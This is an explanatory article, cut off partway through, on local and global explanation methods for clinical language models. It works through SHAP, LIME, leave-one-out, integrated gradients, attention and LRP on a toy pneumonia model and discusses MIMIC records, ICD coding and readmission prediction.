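# Explaining clinical language models: local and global methods, and why explanations need clinical validation

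## What are local and global explanations of a clinical language model?

A clinical language model takes text from a patient's record and returns an output such as a diagnosis code, the probability of an event or the answer to a question. Such models are part of clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP), the computer processing of text written in or about patient care. They contain millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can follow the arithmetic from note to output by reading them, so researchers have developed explanation methods. A local explanation describes why a model gave one output for one input. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole population of inputs.

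### What clinical notes look like

Clinicians write notes quickly and for each other. *Automated Clinical Coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) quotes a typical line from a discharge summary, the narrative a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay: "a [xx] y/o M w/ Hep C, HTN, CKD, a/w HTN emergency". This describes a man with hepatitis C, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease who was admitted with a hypertensive emergency. In the same records, a question mark can stand for uncertainty and a plus sign for a positive test.

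Notes also record what the patient does not have, and software handles this badly. In *Hospital Re-Admission Prediction Using Named Entity Recognition and Explainable Machine Learning*, Dafrallah and Akhloufi (2024) used a program to pick out medical terms in discharge summaries. The program labelled denied conditions as present. The negation detector they added missed phrases such as "negative for". It also treated heart failure as absent, because it took the word "failure" for a negation.

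The length of patient records is a further difficulty. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* (2021) counted an average of 2,740 tokens per discharge summary in one widely used dataset, with 18,429 in the longest. Much of a record is copied text. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one US health system and found that 50.1% of all words were in runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. The same clinical finding may therefore appear several times in a record, which makes it harder to tell which mention a model relied on.

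### What models do with the notes

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) assigns codes to diagnoses, and hospitals record each stay as a set of these codes. Health services use the codes for statistics and planning, and US hospitals use them mainly for billing. A trained coder reads the record, looks up candidate codes, assigns them and verifies them against official guidelines. According to *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020), even a qualified coder may not infer a code that the text does not explicitly mention. *Code Like Humans* (2025) reports that a professional needs about 30 minutes to code an inpatient case, and that the move to the current US version, ICD-10-CM, raised the number of codes from 9,000 to 70,000.

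A coding model has to choose a small set of labels from this very long list, and most labels are rare. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 150 discharge summaries, sampled so that rare codes would count. It scored each system by micro-F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. A neural classifier reached 0.656 on codes with more than 1,000 training examples but only 0.227 on codes with 100 or fewer. A system that leads a large language model through a fixed sequence of coding steps reached 0.560 on the rare codes, but scored close to zero on injury and external-cause codes, which require several linked lookups. A human coder still has to check the output, and to do that they need to see what each suggested code is based on.

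Other models predict outcomes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained one called NYUTron on 7.25 million notes from a New York hospital system (*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, 2023). It predicts readmission within 30 days from the discharge note, and death during the stay from text available at admission. Its reported area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the event above one who did not, was 79.9% for readmission and 94.9% for death in hospital; random guessing gives 50%. In a small test on 20 discharge summaries, it identified 82% of the patients who were readmitted, compared with a median of 50% for six physicians, with the same rate of false alarms.

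Models also answer questions about records. CogStack, a set of tools for clinical text, lets users search notes, radiology reports and laboratory results in ordinary language.

### The MIMIC records

Hospitals seldom release notes because removing everything that could identify a patient is expensive. Much of the research therefore uses a single source, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology builds from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive care between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which covers emergency and intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. The accompanying notes, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), include 331,794 discharge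 summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports, with three underscores in place of each name or other identifier. Researchers must complete training and sign a data use agreement to open the files.

Much of what the field knows thus depends on how one hospital's staff write and code. The ICD codes in MIMIC are also an imperfect answer key because coders assigned them for billing, and some are for conditions that do not appear in the discharge summary. An explanation cannot highlight a correct passage for those codes.

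### One patient, or all patients

Suppose that on the day of discharge, a model flags a patient as at risk of readmission. A local explanation describes why the model flagged this patient, which the doctor may want to know. Someone else in the hospital may want a global explanation, which describes the patterns in the notes that raise predicted readmission risk in general.

Dafrallah and Akhloufi produced both global and local explanations for one model. They reduced each MIMIC-III discharge summary to 99 features, each recording whether a term such as "infarct" or "bleed" was present, and trained a boosted ensemble of decision trees on them. They used SHAP for the global explanation. SHAP divides the credit for each output among the input features, and these shares can then be summarised over many patients. The features that mattered most were "chest", "pain", "infarct" and "hypertension".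 They used LIME for the local explanations. LIME varies one patient's input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. For one patient whose readmission the model correctly predicted, "infarct" and "hypertension" pushed the prediction towards readmission and "pain" pushed it the other way. For another patient, the model correctly predicted no readmission, and the absence of "infarct" was among the main reasons.

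"Chest" ranked high globally but mattered little for either of these patients. The paper attributes this to the difference between local and global explanation. That may be right, since a feature can matter greatly across thousands of patients and hardly at all for two of them. However, the local and global explanations also used different methods, and two patients are too few to separate the effect of method from that of scope. The model's probabilities also need careful interpretation, because it was trained and tested on a sample in which half the patients had been readmitted, whereas only 1,900 of all 33,492 had. A score of 51% therefore does not mean a 51% risk for a patient on a real ward.

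With a model that reads the whole note, even the local question has more than one layer. An early example is the readmission model of Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, which accepts only a limited number of tokens at once. The program splits a patient's notes into *n* passages, computes a probability for each, and combines the highest and the mean probability:

P(readmission) = (P_max + P_mean · n/c) / (1 + n/c)

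The constant *c* sets how quickly the mean gains weight as the number of passages grows. If one passage scores 0.8, three others score 0.1 each, and *c* = 2, the mean is 0.275 and the combined score is 0.45. A complete local explanation would need to identify the passage that contributed most to the score and the words responsible within it, and also show how the three low-scoring passages lowered the combined score.

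### Inherently interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Scope is one way to sort explanations, and the origin of the explanation is another. An inherently interpretable model is one whose own structure can serve as its explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone applies after training. Neither choice settles the scope, as a very simple model makes clear. A bag-of-words regression ignores word order, counts the words in a note and adds up their weights:

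log-odds of readmission = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is the count of one word in the note, each *w* is that word's weight, and *b* is a constant. The list of weights is a global explanation because the same weights apply to every patient. Multiplying each weight by its word's count in one note gives a local explanation of that note's score. Both explanations are exact, and neither requires a separate explanation method.

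| | Local: one output | Global: the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherently interpretable model** | Weight times count for each word of one note, in a bag-of-words regression | The full list of weighted factors in a sparse regression |
| **Post hoc explanation** | LIME scores for one patient | SHAP values summarised over all patients |

*Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* describes a real sparse regression model, which uses coded data instead of notes. Training kept 253 of the 3,388 available variables, and a low lymphocyte percentage and an admission in the past six months top the list of factors that raise risk. A person can read through 253 variables but would find them hard to take in at a glance, so inherent interpretability is a matter of degree.

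Readable models are clearly less accurate in some comparisons but not in others. *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* reviews older work in which a neural network predicted 30-day readmission with an AUC of 0.71, which was not significantly better than a bag-of-words regression. Jiang and colleagues later found that NYUTron's AUC was 12.8% higher than that of a model built on word frequencies. A hospital that wants the larger model's accuracy generally has to rely on post hoc explanation.

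Attention weights are numbers inside many language models that set how strongly each token draws on the others. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, list them among intrinsic methods because the model computes them anyway. This classification is disputed, since a number the model computes is not necessarily an explanation, and researchers have questioned whether attention weights reflect how models reach their outputs.

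Papers also differ in how they use "explainable" and "interpretable". *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) treats the two words as synonyms. *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a review of mostly local methods, reserves "interpretable" for inherently interpretable models and "explainable" for post hoc methods. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) applies "interpretable" to a boosted ensemble of decision trees, which many would call a black box. It is safest to treat the two words as synonyms and to write "inherently interpretable" or "post hoc" where the difference matters.

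### Cases that strain the distinction

SHAP starts from local scores, and averaging them over a dataset produces a ranking for the whole population. This ranking is a global explanation because it describes the model's behaviour across patients, not the reason for any single output. However, averaging can hide differences between patients. If a word raises the score by 0.3 in half of the patients and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, its average effect is zero and the average size of its effect is 0.3, so either figure alone would be misleading. Dafrallah and Akhloufi had a similar problem. Their SHAP results showed that "pain" and "infarct" were influential but not in which direction, so they used LIME to find out. The ranking also depends on which patients are in the dataset, and would change with a different hospital population even if the model stayed the same.

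Reviewers disagree about whether explaining a prediction by citing a similar past patient is local or global. Luo and colleagues count example-based explanations as local, while the review by Huang and colleagues classes case-based reasoning as a global method. The disagreement disappears if we separate a system's design from its use. Always reasoning by comparison is a property of the whole system, but "This patient resembles one who was readmitted" is a reason for one output, and so a local explanation. For example, *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) instructs a language model to compare the patient with two similar cases, write down three or four key factors and then give a probability. It also instructs the model not to treat findings that occur only in the similar cases as present in the patient, a mistake specific to this kind of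 explanation.

Some rules hold for more than one patient but not for all. In the readmission model above, "infarct" had a large effect when "pain" was also present, and "chest" mattered more when "pain" was absent. Such a rule is best called a global explanation for a named subgroup. Without the subgroup's name, a reader will apply the rule to patients for whom the model behaves differently.

### Whether an explanation is right, and for whom

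Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and plausibility is the degree to which it agrees with what a human expert counts as evidence. An explanation can have one without the other. Dafrallah and Akhloufi were surprised by an explanation in which the word "pain" lowered their model's predicted risk of readmission. They suspected that "chest" and "pain" belonged together, but a combined "chest pain" feature was not influential, and they concluded that the matter needed a physician's judgement. An implausible explanation like this one may faithfully reflect the model's use of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound clinical reason for it, or it may be an error of the explanation method.

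The deletion test, a common check of faithfulness, removes the tokens with the highest scores, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If an explanation attributes a prediction to "infarct" but deleting the word barely changes the probability, the explanation may not be faithful.

The most useful kind of explanation depends on the user. Luo and colleagues advise designers to establish first whether the user needs to understand one instance or the whole model, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. A treating clinician needs a local explanation, written in clinical terms and short enough to read while discharging a patient. A coder also needs a local explanation, but it must meet a stricter standard. It must show the evidence span, the passage of the record that supports the code, for every suggested code, because the coding rules forbid inference.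 Coders also have even less time than clinicians. Dong and colleagues estimate that a coder in the Scottish health service handles about 60 cases a day.

Developers need global explanations to find shortcuts and local ones to trace individual errors. A hospital deciding whether to install a model needs a global explanation of how it behaves across the patients the hospital admits, including the subgroups in which it behaves differently. A regulator needs the same for every population in which the model will be used, and evidence that the explanations are faithful. Regulators may also have to consider single cases, because Luo and colleagues read European data protection law as entitling individuals to a meaningful explanation of the logic behind an automated decision.

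## How is one prediction traced back to the words of a note?

The usual local explanation of a text model is a token attribution, which gives each token a score for its contribution to the output. Software then colours the note by these scores to show which words pushed the prediction up or down. Several methods compute such scores, and they can give different results for the same model and note even when none of them contains a mistake. A model small enough to work through by hand illustrates how this happens.

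### A note that denies fever

Suppose that a toy model estimates the probability of pneumonia from three words. It starts at 0.10. It adds 0.30 if the note contains "infiltrate", a radiologist's word for a hazy patch in the lung, and 0.50 if the note contains "fever" without "no". With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is absent, the model is

f = 0.10 + 0.30 · infiltrate + 0.50 · fever · (1 − no)

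One patient's note containing "no", "fever" and "infiltrate" scores 0.40. An empty note scores 0.10, so the three words together raise the score by 0.30.

We know exactly how this model works, so the only task left is to divide the credit for its prediction among the words. "Infiltrate" is easy because it always adds 0.30, regardless of the other words. "Fever" and "no" are harder because neither has a fixed effect. "Fever" adds 0.50 in a note without "no" and nothing in a note with it.

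### Leave-one-out deletion

The simplest method deletes one word, runs the model again and records the difference:

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Deleting "infiltrate" lowers the model's output from 0.40 to 0.10, so the word gets a score of +0.30. Deleting "fever" changes nothing, because "no" had already cancelled its effect, so "fever" gets 0. Deleting "no" raises the output to 0.90, so "no" gets −0.50. The three scores sum to −0.20, although the words together raised the output by 0.30.

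*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats leave-one-out as a reference for other methods because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. Leave-one-out assumes that a word's contribution equals the effect of removing only that word. That assumption is less reliable in clinical records, where about half of the words are copied text. If the toy note mentions "infiltrate" twice, deleting either mention leaves the other, so both score zero and the explanation omits the finding that produced the whole rise.

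### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a note, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and records how much the model's score changes with each addition. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each word's changes.

"Infiltrate" adds 0.30 in every order. In half of the orders "fever" enters before "no", so "fever" adds 0.50 and "no" then takes 0.50 away. In the other half "no" comes first and neither word changes anything. The averages are +0.25 for "fever" and −0.25 for "no", and the three values sum to 0.30, exactly the rise above the empty note. In general,

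φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where *M* is the number of words, *S* runs over every set of the other words, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built SHAP on this formula. It showed that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the difference between the output and the base value. An absent feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, that feature's score must not fall.

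Both calculations for the toy note are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word from the note as the doctor wrote it. A Shapley value is the word's average effect over all the partial notes. The whole +0.25 for "fever" comes from the two partial notes that contain "fever" but not "no" (one with "infiltrate", one without), neither of which a doctor wrote. A display that colours every word with a clearly positive Shapley value will therefore highlight "fever" in a note that denies fever. A clinician would probably conclude that the model had missed the negation, which it had handled correctly.

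### LIME

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model with a simple one that holds only near a single note. The program works in four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the note and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
3. It weights each copy *z* by its closeness to the original *x*, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). *D* is a distance, such as the cosine distance for text, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
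4. It fits a linear model *g* to the copies by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with at most *K* words in the result.

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation, so LIME assumes that the score is roughly a sum of separate word effects for texts close to the note.

In the toy model that assumption fails for "fever" and "no", so the scores depend on the weighting. A three-word note has only eight versions, so we can use them all instead of sampling. With equal weights, the fit gives +0.25 for "fever" and −0.25 for "no", the same as the Shapley values. If each deleted word divides a version's weight by three, the fit gives +0.125 and −0.375. As the weight concentrates on versions with at most one word missing, the scores approach 0 and −0.50, the leave-one-out scores. Few people who look at a highlighted note will know which σ was used.

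On a real note, LIME has to sample, so two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later identified the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), a study of business process data, found that LIME became less stable as the number of features grew, probably because the same number of samples covers a larger space more thinly. LIME is likely to have the same problem on a discharge summary with hundreds of different words.

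The original LIME paper illustrates the method with a model that predicts a patient has flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" count for the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it. Treating "no fatigue" as a single feature avoids the difficulty in the toy note, but the text version of LIME uses single words. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem with "not", which has opposite effects in "not good" and "not bad". LIME's text version also switches all mentions of a word on or off together. This prevents copied findings from cancelling each other out, but it gives "fever" one combined score for "no fever on admission" and "fever overnight".

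### SHAP on long text

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, and there are 2^M of them. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets and fits a linear model just as LIME does, but with a different weighting. A version that keeps *s* of the *M* words gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *M*. The weight is largest for versions that keep nearly all the words or nearly none, whereas LIME favours only the former. With this weighting the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

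The model also has to produce an output for a note with words missing. SHAP defines that output as the average prediction given the words that remain, and in practice it usually treats features as independent. Words in a note are not independent; for example, "denies" makes certain other words far more likely to follow.

For text, the SHAP software offers a partition method. It arranges the tokens in a tree, with neighbouring tokens in the same branch, and divides credit between large chunks first and then within them. The resulting scores are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but take the grouping into account. According to the SHAP documentation, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, instead of exponentially. If the number of runs is limited, the calculation stops early, and credit then often stays on a whole chunk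 of text, according to SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook. This would help in the toy note, where "no fever" as a whole contributes nothing. A reader would understand the model better from a score of 0 on the phrase than from +0.25 and −0.25 on its two words.

### Gradients

The methods so far need only the model's inputs and outputs. Gradient methods use the network itself. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and calculus gives the rate at which the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the number it belongs to and adds up the products for a token:

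R_t = ∇f(x_t) · x_t

Applying this to the toy model means treating each word as a variable that can take any value from 0 to 1. With all three variables at 1, changing "fever" slightly has no effect, while changing "no" changes the model's score at a rate of −0.50. The three word scores are +0.30, 0 and −0.50, the same as with leave-one-out.

The method assumes that the rate of change at the note holds all the way down to zero, and this assumption can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises with *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for an output it fully determines. When a model is already almost certain of pneumonia, its score may be similarly flat, making every word seem unimportant.

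Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x′* that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the note and averages the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the note, all three dials in the toy model turn up together. The rate for "fever" is 0.50 · (1 − α), which falls from 0.50 to 0 and averages 0.25. The rate for "no" is −0.50 · α, which averages −0.25. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same result as the Shapley values in this example. Its scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

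Integrated gradients and the Shapley method do not agree for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from a baseline of 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to the smaller input, while the Shapley method splits it equally between the two. They concede that the choice between these results is somewhat subjective.

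Software approximates the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were generally enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the correct total. In the toy model, that total is 0.30. Evaluating the model at the end of each of 4 equal steps gives 0.175, and using 50 steps gives 0.29.

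### Attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each token draws information from other tokens through attention. For each token, the network computes a relevance score *s* for every token it can draw on, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The result is a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors *v*, which carry the information that attention passes on:

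a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)  output = Σ_i a_i · v_i

Attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Using these weights as an explanation takes no extra computation. Some medical coding models base their explanations on attention, including CAML, from *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018). CAML extracts a snippet of text for each code.

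A high attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution, although the explanation assumes it does. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for pneumonia from evidence against it. A token with a large weight also contributes little if its value vector is small. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) adds that models often compute attention over representations that already mix several tokens. By a late layer, the representation at the position of "fever" may be closer to "fever denied".

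A transformer also has many layers, each with its own attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the matrices of these weights across layers to trace attention back to the input. Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the parts of the network that process each token separately, as You and colleagues point out. AttInGrad, which *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) examines for medical coding, multiplies attention weights by the size of the gradient-times-input scores.

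### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit *j* holds an amount of relevance *R_j* and distributes it among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε) ] · R_j

Here *z_ij* is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*, and ε is a tiny number, with the same sign as the sum, that prevents division by zero. If a unit with relevance 2 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what ε and the network's constant terms absorb (*Playing the network backward*, 2026).

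Attention makes relevance harder to trace because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the note. One method treats the weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the value vectors. If "no" acted only by changing how much attention other tokens give to "fever", this method would give that effect no score. Another method, AttnLRP, splits relevance equally between the weights and the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that a modified form of gradient times input produces both variants, which makes them simple and fast to run.

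LRP assumes that its rules divide credit sensibly at each step, so its result depends on how the calculation is written. You et al. demonstrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and a rule that splits relevance equally at each multiplication. The inputs 2, 3 and 4 get 6, 6 and 12 when the product is grouped as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when it is grouped as 2 × (3 × 4). Leave-one-out gives each input 24 under both groupings.

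The toy model has the same weakness. In the formula above, the term for fever equals zero, so LRP passes nothing back to "fever" or "no". If a programmer multiplies out the bracket, the term becomes 0.50 · fever − 0.50 · fever · no. LRP then gives "fever" 0.50 from the first part and −0.25, half of −0.50, from the second, for a total of +0.25. "No" gets the other −0.25. Both versions return the same probability for every note, but LRP highlights "fever" in only one of them.

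| Method | infiltrate | fever | no | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.30 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Shapley values | +0.30 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| LIME, equal weights | +0.30 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| LIME, a third of the weight per deleted word | +0.30 | +0.125 | −0.375 | +0.05 |
| Gradient times input | +0.30 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | +0.30 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
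| LRP, formula as first written | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| LRP, bracket multiplied out | +0.30 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.30 |

The methods all agree on "infiltrate", the word that acts alone, but differ on the two words that interact. Real models contain many interactions. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP's partition method with integrated gradients on 200 research abstracts, which a model had classified by the rigour of the study. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.367 over 80,901 tokens, although both methods did about equally well in a deletion test. Checking whether such scores are faithful to the model requires separate tests.

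### The cost on a long note

The average discharge summary in MIMIC-III has 2,740 tokens. The table shows roughly how much computation each method needs to explain one output for a note of that length, assuming the model can process the whole note at once.

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | None beyond the prediction itself |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward |
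| LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward, with some overhead |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Leave-one-out | 2,740 |
| LIME | One per sampled copy, for example 5,000 |
| SHAP partition, full calculation | In the order of 2,740², or 7.5 million |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^2740, a number with 825 digits |

Nobody runs the last two in full. Zhou and colleagues' partition method used 86 masked versions for a sequence of 512 tokens, so many scores applied to chunks rather than single tokens. LRP has a modest overhead, which *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) found stayed within a factor of ten of the original computation.

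In *Don't be fooled* (2023), integrated gradients took 717 minutes to explain 3,063 samples from MIMIC-III, or about 14 seconds each, while SHAP and LIME took about 26 seconds each. On electrocardiograms, the times for integrated gradients and SHAP differed ninefold, so the ratio depends heavily on the model and the data. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to produce the scores directly, took 2,039 minutes to train and then explained all the MIMIC-III samples in 18 seconds.

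In medical coding, one note may receive fifteen codes, and each needs its own explanation. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for every code. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP can use the same model runs for every code, since each run returns scores for all of them.

### Choices that change the highlights

**The baseline or mask token.** Every method that compares a word with its absence needs a way to represent that absence. Programs may delete the word, replace it with a special mask token, or set its embedding to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding for text. They acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

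The baseline should also produce a neutral prediction, but it may not. Zhou and colleagues used a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Their model gave this empty text an 11.7% probability of being a rigorous study, although 41.5% of the studies in their sample were rigorous. If an abstract has a predicted probability of 60%, the contributions of its tokens add up to 48.3 percentage points with the padding baseline, but would add up to only 18.5 with a baseline at 41.5%. They warn that their baseline may inflate the contributions of the words most associated with rigour. More generally, Arras and colleagues note that users normally have no correct explanation against which to tune such a choice.

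Models often split medical terms into pieces, so the program has to combine the pieces' scores into one score per word. Suppose that "infiltrate" becomes three pieces with scores of 0.18, 0.15 and −0.03, and that "fever" is one token with a score of 0.25. Adding the three scores gives "infiltrate" 0.30 and ranks it above "fever", while averaging them gives it 0.10 and ranks it below.

Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, had to make these decisions to pool word scores over a large dataset of German long-term care assessments. They added the scores of each word's pieces, averaged word scores in phrases of up to three words, left out stop words (very common words that carry little meaning) and discarded negative scores, which they considered ambiguous to interpret. Those steps may suit a search for general patterns, but they would be hazardous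 for a clinician reading one note. Many English stop-word lists contain "no". Applying such a list to the toy note's Shapley values removes "no" and leaves "fever" with +0.25. Discarding negative scores has the same effect. Adding the scores of "no" and "fever" before any filtering gives 0, which is what the phrase contributed.

**Splitting long notes.** Many models accept only 512 tokens at once. Şerbetci and colleagues' texts averaged about 1,500, so they divided each into overlapping segments and pooled the results. Truncating every text at 512 tokens instead lowered the model's average F1 score from 65.4 to 50.1 out of 100, below the 58.9 of a bag-of-words model. Truncation also makes the explanation misleading, because a reader may assume the model gave little weight to the unhighlighted words after the cut, when it never received them.

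If a segment boundary falls between "no" and "fever", the second segment contains "fever" without its negation, and the toy model would add 0.50. Overlapping segments make this less likely, but a token in an overlap then has two scores, which the program must combine.

Word scores from different passages also need rescaling before they can be compared. In ClinicalBERT's formula, with four passages and *c* = 2, the highest-scoring passage counts for half of the final score and each of the others for a sixth. A word that raises its passage's probability by 0.12 therefore adds 0.06 to the final score if it is in the top passage, but only 0.02 if it is in another.

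Showing every score would cover the note in colour, so the software shows only the highest. Ribeiro and colleagues used a fixed maximum of *K* words and suggested adapting it to what the user can handle. In LIME, this limit also affects the calculation, because the program first selects *K* words and then fits their weights. Copied text can cause a threshold to hide an important word by splitting its score across repeated mentions. If ten mentions of "infiltrate" share its Shapley value of 0.30 equally, each gets 0.03, and a threshold of 0.05 hides them all, while "fever", mentioned once with a value of 0.25, stays highlighted.

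### Counterfactual edits and similar cases

Instead of scoring words, some local explanations give a small edit to the input that would change the output. These are called counterfactual explanations. Suppose the hospital flags notes with a score of 0.50 or more. The toy note scores 0.40, and removing "no" would raise it to 0.90, so the explanation is that the model would have flagged the patient if the note had reported a fever. Luo and colleagues expect ordinary users to find this form more intuitive. It also shows the negation, which highlighting "fever" does not.

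The edited note has to be one that a clinician might write. If the same note records a temperature of 36.8 °C, changing "no fever" to "fever" produces a contradiction, and the model's response to a contradictory note may be poor evidence of how it responds to real ones. Several edits may change the output equally well, and the program then has to select which to show. A counterfactual describes only the model, so it gives no information about what a fever would have meant for this patient's lungs.

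Luo and colleagues also describe a related technique that works in the opposite direction. It holds a few words fixed, replaces the rest with similar ones, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In the toy model, holding "no" fixed keeps the note below 0.50 whatever replaces the other two words. The single word "no" therefore explains the missing flag, though neither Shapley values nor a display of positive scores would have put it first.

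The other alternative is to show similar past cases, as a colleague might mention a patient from last month. The simplest version searches for the training notes whose internal representations lie closest to the new one. Influence functions, which Jin and colleagues describe, look instead for the training cases that did most to shape the prediction. They estimate how the model's error on the new note would change if training had given one past case slightly more weight:

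influence ≈ −∇L(new note)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(past case)

*L* is the model's error on a case, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For a model with millions of parameters, *H* is too large to compute directly, so the software approximates the product. The estimate also assumes that the error changes smoothly as the parameters change.

The two searches can return different patients, since a note may resemble the new one without having had much effect on training. Either way, the reader still has to work out what the notes have in common. Two notes may lie close together because both patients had pneumonia, or because the same doctor wrote both from the same template.

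## How can a model's behaviour across all patients be explained?

A highlighted note or a similar past case explains only one output. To learn how a readmission model generally handles patients with asthma, someone would have to read thousands of these explanations to find the pattern. Global methods search for that pattern directly. They are rare in work on clinical text. Huang and colleagues counted five studies that used global methods and 37 that used local ones.

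### Reading the weights of a simple model

The word weights of a bag-of-words regression are a ready-made global explanation, but a weight alone does not show how much a word matters across the population, because a word with a large weight may hardly ever occur. The usual correction multiplies the weight by the word's average value in the data:

importance_j = w_j · x̄_j

Suppose "dialysis" has a weight of 2.0 and appears in 1 of every 100 notes, while "oedema" has a weight of 0.2 and appears in 40. Their importances are 0.02 and 0.08, so "oedema" ranks higher despite its smaller weight.

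Words that occur together make the list harder to interpret. If "infarct" and "troponin" always appeared in the same notes, training could give all the weight to either word or divide it between them, and the predictions would be identical. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives each word half the weight, and both may then drop out of the top of the list. The list also describes only the bag-of-words model, so a hospital that runs a transformer needs another method.

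### Combining local scores over a dataset

One way is to compute local scores for every note and pool them. Şerbetci and colleagues compared this with readable weights on 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits, submitted to the Medical Service Berlin-Brandenburg in Germany between 2017 and 2019. An assessor scores each applicant's independence in six modules, such as mobility, cognitive skills and self-sufficiency, and a weighted total sets the overall level of care. They trained models to predict these seven results from the assessor's written notes. Their aim was to find circumstances that the Medical Service's hand-made lists of criteria might be missing, not to automate the decision.

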